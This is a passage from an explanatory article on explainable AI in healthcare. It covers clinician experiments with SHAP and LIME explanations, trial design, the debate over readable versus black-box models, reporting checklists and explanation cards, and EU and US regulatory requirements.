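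Less experienced clinicians may gain more from explanations than experts do. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists. In the CORONET study, 52% of participants said the explained version helped more in cases where they were unsure, while 22% said it helped less. The average improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with less expertise found the tool more helpful, but this was true even without an explanation.

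In the ultrasound study, clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would improve with explanations. Those who afterwards called the explanations helpful had improved more, whereas the intensive care doctors' ratings were unrelated to their behaviour. Ratings may therefore be informative for some tasks, but researchers cannot assume this without also measuring decisions.

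In a study that Haas and colleagues describe, radiologists who saw heat maps made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only a black-box model's output, but they overruled wrong outputs less often. The net benefit of showing heat maps depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

The most promising changes to SHAP charts are simple. The cardiology participants asked for normal ranges beside the blood values and for trends over time. Eight of the 15 wanted more than one type of explanation, and Haas and colleagues propose showing the SHAP chart first, with the table of changed blood values one click away. The table needs limits on the values it can suggest. One cardiologist said that a sodium level of 155 in the table would be incompatible with life, and worried that somebody might give a blood transfusion just to raise haemoglobin.

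In the CORONET study, 22 of 23 participating clinicians wanted to know how certain a prediction was, and 20 wanted to know which features contributed to it. The MHRA's group recommends training clinicians to recognise when to disregard a model's advice, and choosing a simpler model when it performs about as well as a complex one. These proposals are reasonable, but none of these studies tested whether they reduce errors.

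### What a trial of patient outcomes would need

A trial of explanations would need at least two groups of patients whose doctors see predictions from the same model, but only one group's doctors would also see explanations. A third group receiving usual care would show whether the model itself helps. Without the prediction-only group, a benefit could come entirely from the prediction, as it may have in the early trials of the Prescience anaesthesia system.

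Randomising wards or hospitals instead of individual patients would make sense. A doctor who has learned from explanations that the model relies heavily on lactate might use that knowledge for later patients whose predictions come without explanations. This would make the groups more alike and hide some of the explanations' effect.

The trial would also have to be large. Suppose 10% of patients die when doctors see only the prediction, and explanations would reduce this to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial that randomised individuals would need about 13,500 patients per group. A trial that randomised wards of 100 patients each would need about twice as many if 1% of the variation in outcomes was due to differences between wards. Most of the experiments with health professionals described here had fewer than 100 participants, and none put real patients at risk.

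Counting deaths alone would not show why explanations helped or failed, so researchers would also need to record what doctors planned before they saw the prediction and what they did afterwards. They would need to do this in every group, because writing down a plan can change a decision. They could then measure appropriate reliance, missed cases, unnecessary treatment and time spent. Explanations can improve patients' outcomes only if they change a decision for which a better option exists, so researchers should specify before the trial which decisions they expect explanations to change.

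Researchers cannot deliberately give doctors dangerous advice about real patients, so they should test responses to wrong predictions in a simulation first. Nagendran and colleagues suggest six conditions that combine safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. This design would show whether doctors can tell good explanations from poor ones, which the group's own experiment could not. Researchers would have to check beforehand how faithful the explanations are to the model. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a poor result came from an inaccurate chart or from the way doctors used an accurate one.

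Haas and colleagues point out that in Europe a system generally needs certification as a medical device before it can be tested in live practice, but certification requires evidence that the system is transparent. Simulations with the intended users can supply some of that evidence before a trial with patients begins.

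## Deciding whether to use these tools and what to report with them

The experiments with clinicians do not show that explanations lead to better care, and researchers disagree about whether to use them. Some want interpretable models to replace black boxes for any decision with serious consequences. Others accept black boxes but distrust explanations of single predictions and would judge the models by validation. A third group defends explanations, provided that researchers state the limits of these methods.

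### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A readable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

Rudin adds that black-box predictions are hard to combine with information the model does not use. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. The CORONET tool also did not use the chemotherapy complications that made admission necessary.

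Complex models also leave more room for input errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain an error. With nine features, as in Xu and colleagues' heart failure model, the figure would be about 9%. This argument is weaker for models that take their inputs straight from the hospital record.

As an alternative, Rudin shows a score for the risk of re-arrest, with five yes-or-no items and a total between −1 and 4. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%, so anyone can see what one more point would do. One family of algorithms for building readable models minimises

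share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the accuracy the analyst would give up to make the model one term smaller. With λ = 0.01, a new term must cut the error by at least one percentage point. This works poorly for rare outcomes. If 4% of patients have the outcome, predicting that nobody will have it is wrong only 4% of the time, so at most four terms could ever qualify. For clinical scores, it is better to measure the error in the predicted probabilities.

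Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

Rudin's argument that explanations can be wrong fits some methods better than others. Her example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time, describes a simple model fitted to copy a black box. SHAP values always add up to the prediction, and they mislead mainly when readers infer something else from them, such as the effect of changing a feature. Calling such outputs "summaries of predictions", as Rudin suggests, would help prevent that misreading.

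Readable models also take more effort to build, and clinicians can still misread them. In the Pavia study, clinicians rated a readable model, a Bayesian network, below a SHAP chart. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares the main responses to black boxes and still considers readable models the most promising, both for making sure a model works on new patients and for helping clinicians use it well.

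### The case for relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, accept that explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour. They object to using explanations for individual patients, because users often cannot tell whether such an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead.

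In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues call this false reassurance "ersatz understanding". A post-hoc explanation may not contain the actual reasons for a prediction, but it leaves users thinking they understand the model. It can also obscure who or what was responsible for a mistake, because investigators would be studying an approximation of the model.

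Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users work with it, and they want clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They compare such a system to a drug. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they trust it because experts have examined the evidence.

Validation can miss faults too. HealthExec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses* reports on a study in which imaging models relied on shortcuts that also worked on external data. If two hospitals both used portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, a network that relied on the word "portable" on the image would do well at both but fail at a hospital that used portable machines for everyone. Rudin, who cites a real network that picked up this word, concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the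 problem.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also argue that a hospital need not choose between validation and explanation. They find the comparison with drugs misleading, because medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, for example, because somebody has to recognise when the machine is failing.

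### The case for explanations with stated limits

Cinà and colleagues answer seven criticisms of explanation methods. They concede that the methods can be unreliable and advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible. But they don't think misuse is a reason to abandon the methods. Researchers also often misunderstand p-values, and the remedy for that is better training, not an end to significance tests.

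Their reply to Ghassemi and colleagues depends on the type of data. A highlighted patch of an image may look like a kidney to a doctor, but nobody knows whether the network recognised a kidney. A feature such as glucose has a clear meaning, so a clinician can at least consider whether it is a plausible reason for the prediction and report a suspicious pattern to the developers.

This reply is only a partial answer. A doctor who knows what glucose means still can't tell from that whether the bar for glucose is faithful to the model or whether the prediction is right. In the MHRA workshops, experts accepted LIME's reasons as clinically valid even though the prediction was wrong.

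The case for using these tools is stronger for developers, who can test a suspicion by rerunning the model. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before an expensive trial, or to choose which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups.

*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* takes a similar position. It accepts post-hoc explanations if researchers also test their stability, report them transparently and validate the model clinically, and it keeps readable models as a benchmark. It would also reject a model whose main features lack a plausible mechanism. That goes too far for a model meant only to predict. In the simulated kidney patients, for example, insulin helped the prediction because it stood in for diabetes. An implausible feature is a reason to investigate the model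 before deciding whether to reject it.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Much of this dispute depends on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth for structured data with meaningful features. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data improved performance much more.

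Babic and colleagues agree about predictions based on relatively few items from a medical record, but they expect a real loss for images and genetic sequences. Clinical studies already described here give a mixed answer:

| Prediction | Readable model (AUROC) | Black-box model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital with heart failure (Xu and colleagues) | Logistic regression (0.694) | XGBoost (0.704) |
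| Death in hospital, all intensive care (Karim and colleagues) | Logistic regression (0.728) | XGBoost (0.803) |
| Death after a haemorrhagic stroke (Feng and colleagues) | Logistic regression (0.822) | Transformer (0.849) |
| Death within a year, from notes (Jain and colleagues) | Logistic regression (0.82) | LSTM with attention (0.83) |

The gap of 0.075 in Karim and colleagues' study is large, but part of it may be the cost of straight lines and not of readability. Both a very low and a very high temperature can signal danger. A logistic regression with one coefficient for temperature has to treat the risk as always rising or always falling. An additive model can use a curve:

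log-odds = constant + f₁(temperature) + f₂(age) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can inspect separately. Karim and colleagues did not include such a model, so their results do not show how much of the gap it would close.

Caruana and colleagues made this comparison on their pneumonia data in 2015. Their additive model with pairwise interactions had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest. Cinà and colleagues also cite a readable stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning method. These are favourable examples from researchers who specialise in readable models, so they show that a readable model can be as accurate as less readable ones, but not that it usually is.

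An analyst can use the software already in place to measure how much performance a particular model would lose if it were simplified. If each XGBoost tree is limited to one split, it depends on only one feature, and adding up the trees for a feature gives that feature's curve. Günther and colleagues used the similar CatBoost software to build an additive heart disease model from 300 such trees. Allowing two splits per tree adds pairwise interactions. The analyst can compare these restricted models with the full one on the same patients, looking at calibration as well as AUROC and giving a confidence interval for each difference.

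If an additive model predicts as well as a more complex one, there is little need for SHAP. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) makes this point about a proof that SHAP gives the right answer for additive models without interactions. People can already read those models' curves, and the proof does not settle whether SHAP is right for models with interactions.

### Using SHAP to improve a readable model

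In *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data*, Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used SHAP to design a readable model, so that doctors would not have to interpret a black box. Their records covered 220,341 patients aged 50 or older in the Lothian region of Scotland, of whom 8,489 (3.85%) had a fall or a related injury within a year.

The readable model was a Cox regression, which predicts how soon an event will happen. It multiplies a baseline rate of falls by a factor for each patient, calculated from a weighted sum of the features. The black box was a random survival forest, a random forest adapted to time-to-event data. Yan and Tsaftaris explained the forest with SHAP and used the attributions to make three kinds of recommendation for the Cox model: which features to drop, which to model with a curve, and which pairs needed an interaction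 term.

Of 59 candidate features, the method dropped 15. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's area, and it let the effect of age vary with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and the use of loop diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). The team then repeated the analysis with all 409 available features:

| Measure | 59 features, original Cox | 59 features, revised Cox | 409 features, original Cox | 409 features, revised Cox |
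|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Parameters | 73 | 70 | 423 | 129 |
| Calibration slope (ideal is 1) | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.846 | 0.952 |

The C-index, which resembles AUROC, is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who fell sooner. The gain from 0.715 to 0.719 means about four more correctly ordered pairs in every 1,000 (95% confidence interval 1 to 7), which few doctors would notice.

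The benefit is clearer with 409 features. The revised model used less than a third as many parameters as the original, and its predictions were better calibrated. The original model's calibration slope of 0.846 means that its predictions were too extreme. If it predicted 2.7 times the typical rate of falls for a patient, the actual rate would be about 2.3 times the typical rate.

SHAP can be less reliable when it is used to suggest terms for a Cox model than when it is used for a bedside chart. If it suggests a useless interaction, adding that interaction will not improve the Cox model's performance on the test patients, and the team can remove it. The doctor sees only the Cox model, so nobody has to trust the attributions. An analyst who copies the approach should also fit two other Cox models, as Yan and Tsaftaris did: one with curves for the continuous features and a penalised one with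 all pairwise interactions. Either might do as well without SHAP. All the Scottish patients came from one region, and the team tested the falls model only on a random fifth of them.

### Choosing by purpose

Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* what an explanation must enable a clinician, patient or healthcare organisation to understand and do. The answer and the best tool both depend on the explanation's purpose.

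SHAP, LIME and attention weights are all worth using for debugging, because the analyst can check each suspicious feature by rerunning the model. A false alarm wastes only a little time.

A researcher who wants to describe a model of a whole cohort should fit an additive model or a regression first. If this model predicts about as well as the black box, it is better to publish its curves or coefficients than a SHAP ranking. If it predicts clearly worse, a SHAP ranking with intervals from refitted models is reasonable, as long as the researcher does not present the ranking as a list of causes.

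At the bedside, a doctor mainly needs a calibrated risk, an indication of its uncertainty and a warning when an important input is missing. The existing experiments do not justify adding a SHAP or LIME chart by default. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see the new output. For the three-factor patient, the screen could show that the predicted risk falls from 70% to 40% with normal blood pressure and to 20% with normal lactate. It should state that these are changes in the model's output, not expected effects of treatment.

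The standard is highest when a decision has to be justified to a patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would insist on a readable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because the process has to be fair. A patient could then check the recorded values and challenge the rules.

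A SHAP chart cannot fill this role because, depending on which reference patients the hospital chose, it could show either lactate or blood pressure as the main reason for the same three-factor patient's prediction. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* notes that some people consider explanations essential to informed consent, but warns that current post-hoc methods cannot provide the reasons behind an individual patient's prediction.

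### A checklist for attributions

If a team does publish attributions, readers need to know how it calculated them. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output it explains; what counts as a feature and how the chart displays it; the reference data |
| The method | How it treats missing features; how it samples or combines them; which mathematical properties it has; approximation error and random seeds |
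| The evidence | A sanity check; a test of faithfulness and one of stability; known weaknesses that apply to the case |

One sanity check replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones and recalculates the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they cannot depend much on what the model learned. An explanation method needs to pass this check, but passing does little to prove that its attributions are accurate, since inaccurate ones can also change.

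Sarpong and Commey report the items on the list for a TreeSHAP explanation of a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 features. They used 1,000 reference cases and interventional SHAP, calculated the SHAP values exactly, and found a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. These details fit in one paragraph, so lack of space is not a good reason to omit them.

Their faithfulness result shows why a number needs an interpretation. They report an infidelity of 0.012, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions imply and the actual change. If the output is a probability, the typical error is the square root of 0.012, or about 11 percentage points. A reader needs to know how large the actual changes were to tell whether that is good. The checklist is a proposal that no professional body has to follow.

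### The medical explanation card

Unlike the checklist, which is written for researchers, the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in October 2026 are meant for the people who use the explanations. A card combines an explanation with tests of how far it holds and instructions for reading it. The company or team that provides the explanation must prepare the card, so the doctor does not have to guess which conclusions are safe.

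Their medical card explains a heart disease prediction to a doctor. It first gives the classification, "sick", and a score of 0.565, with a note that positive scores mean sick. It then describes the patients to whom the explanation applies, who are the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. They are all men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, and the card gives similar ranges for the other features.

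Each feature then has its own dependence plot of the neighbours' SHAP values, with a trend line and the band of prediction changes described earlier. To draw the band, the software calculates a curve for each neighbour:

c(t) = f(neighbour with the feature set to t) − f(neighbour) + φ

where f is the model's output, t is the new value and φ is the neighbour's SHAP value for the feature. Adding φ makes each curve pass through that neighbour's dot. The highest and lowest of these curves at every value of t form the edges of the band.

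In the three-factor example, the band for age would shrink to the trend line, because age does not interact with the other factors. The band for low blood pressure would be wide, a sign that a doctor should not read its SHAP value as the effect of correcting the blood pressure.

The card still has weaknesses. The score is probably a log-odds, which would make 0.565 a probability of about 64%, but a doctor could easily read it as 56.5%. An age range of 33 years is also a loose definition of similar patients. The band comes from the neighbours the software tested, so another patient within the same ranges could fall outside it. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether cards reduce misreading to future studies.

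### A reporting list for the three-factor example

The list below combines the checklist's technical details with the card's instructions for reading. The right-hand column uses the patient with high lactate (L), old age (A) and low blood pressure (B):

| Item | Entry for the three-factor example |
|---|---|
| Model and output scale | Risk = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10A + 0.30LB. The output is a probability, and this patient's is 0.70. |
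| SHAP version | Interventional, calculated exactly from all eight coalitions. Lactate 0.35, age 0.10, blood pressure 0.15. |
| Background data | One reference patient with none of the factors, whose risk is 0.10. If half the reference patients had high lactate only, blood pressure would rank first. |
| LIME settings | Kernel width 1.30 (the default for three features), each factor present in half the copies, and enough copies to make random variation negligible. R² is 0.89, and the fitted equation gives 64.5% instead of 70%. |
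| Correlated features | Shock can cause both high lactate and low blood pressure. The calculation changes them separately, so some of its combinations may be rare in real patients. |
| Stability | No variation between runs, because the calculation is exact. The formula is fixed, so there are no refits to compare. |
| Faithfulness test | Deletion score 0.11, against 0.22 for a random order (lower is better). Insertion score 0.72, against 0.56 (higher is better). |
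| Permitted reading | "Compared with a patient who has none of the factors, SHAP assigns 15 of the extra 60 percentage points to low blood pressure." |
| Readings to rule out | "Normal blood pressure would lower the model's risk by 15 points." The model's risk would fall by 30. "Treating the blood pressure would lower the patient's risk of death." The model cannot show this. |

A real study would add the software version, the random seed, the number of perturbed copies LIME used and the results of refitting the model on resampled patients. It would also report the model's calibration, because a doctor has little use for an explanation of a wrong risk estimate, however well documented.

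The three-factor model is itself readable, so its formula would serve readers better than any of these attributions.

### What guidelines and laws require

The TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline has no legal force, and its checklist does not name SHAP or LIME. Its 27 main items cover topics such as the data, how the researchers built the model, and the model's performance and limitations. Authors should also give enough detail, such as a formula or code, for others to calculate predictions for new patients.

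*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes TRIPOD+AI as focused mainly on complete reporting, not on how to produce explanations. It also cites the guideline's item 12e as a requirement for transparent explanation, but that item concerns performance measures such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. A SHAP plot therefore doesn't prove that researchers have followed the guideline.

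Article 13 of the EU AI Act governs what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the deployer, such as a hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must include the information needed to do so. According to Günther and colleagues, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products under Annex I, which includes medical devices.

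Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only Annex III systems, which include those for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. It does not cover a risk model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

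The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general start date, including for Article 86. The later dates that Günther and colleagues give are for Articles 8 to 15. Since Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. Neither article mentions SHAP or LIME. Günther and colleagues believe that explanation cards could help satisfy both, but the technical standards that will guide compliance are still being developed. EU data protection law also requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions.

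In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals. The law does not mention SHAP or LIME.

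The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and its validation results, but does not specify an explanation method. A SHAP chart alone would not be enough, because it does not describe the training data or give validation results.
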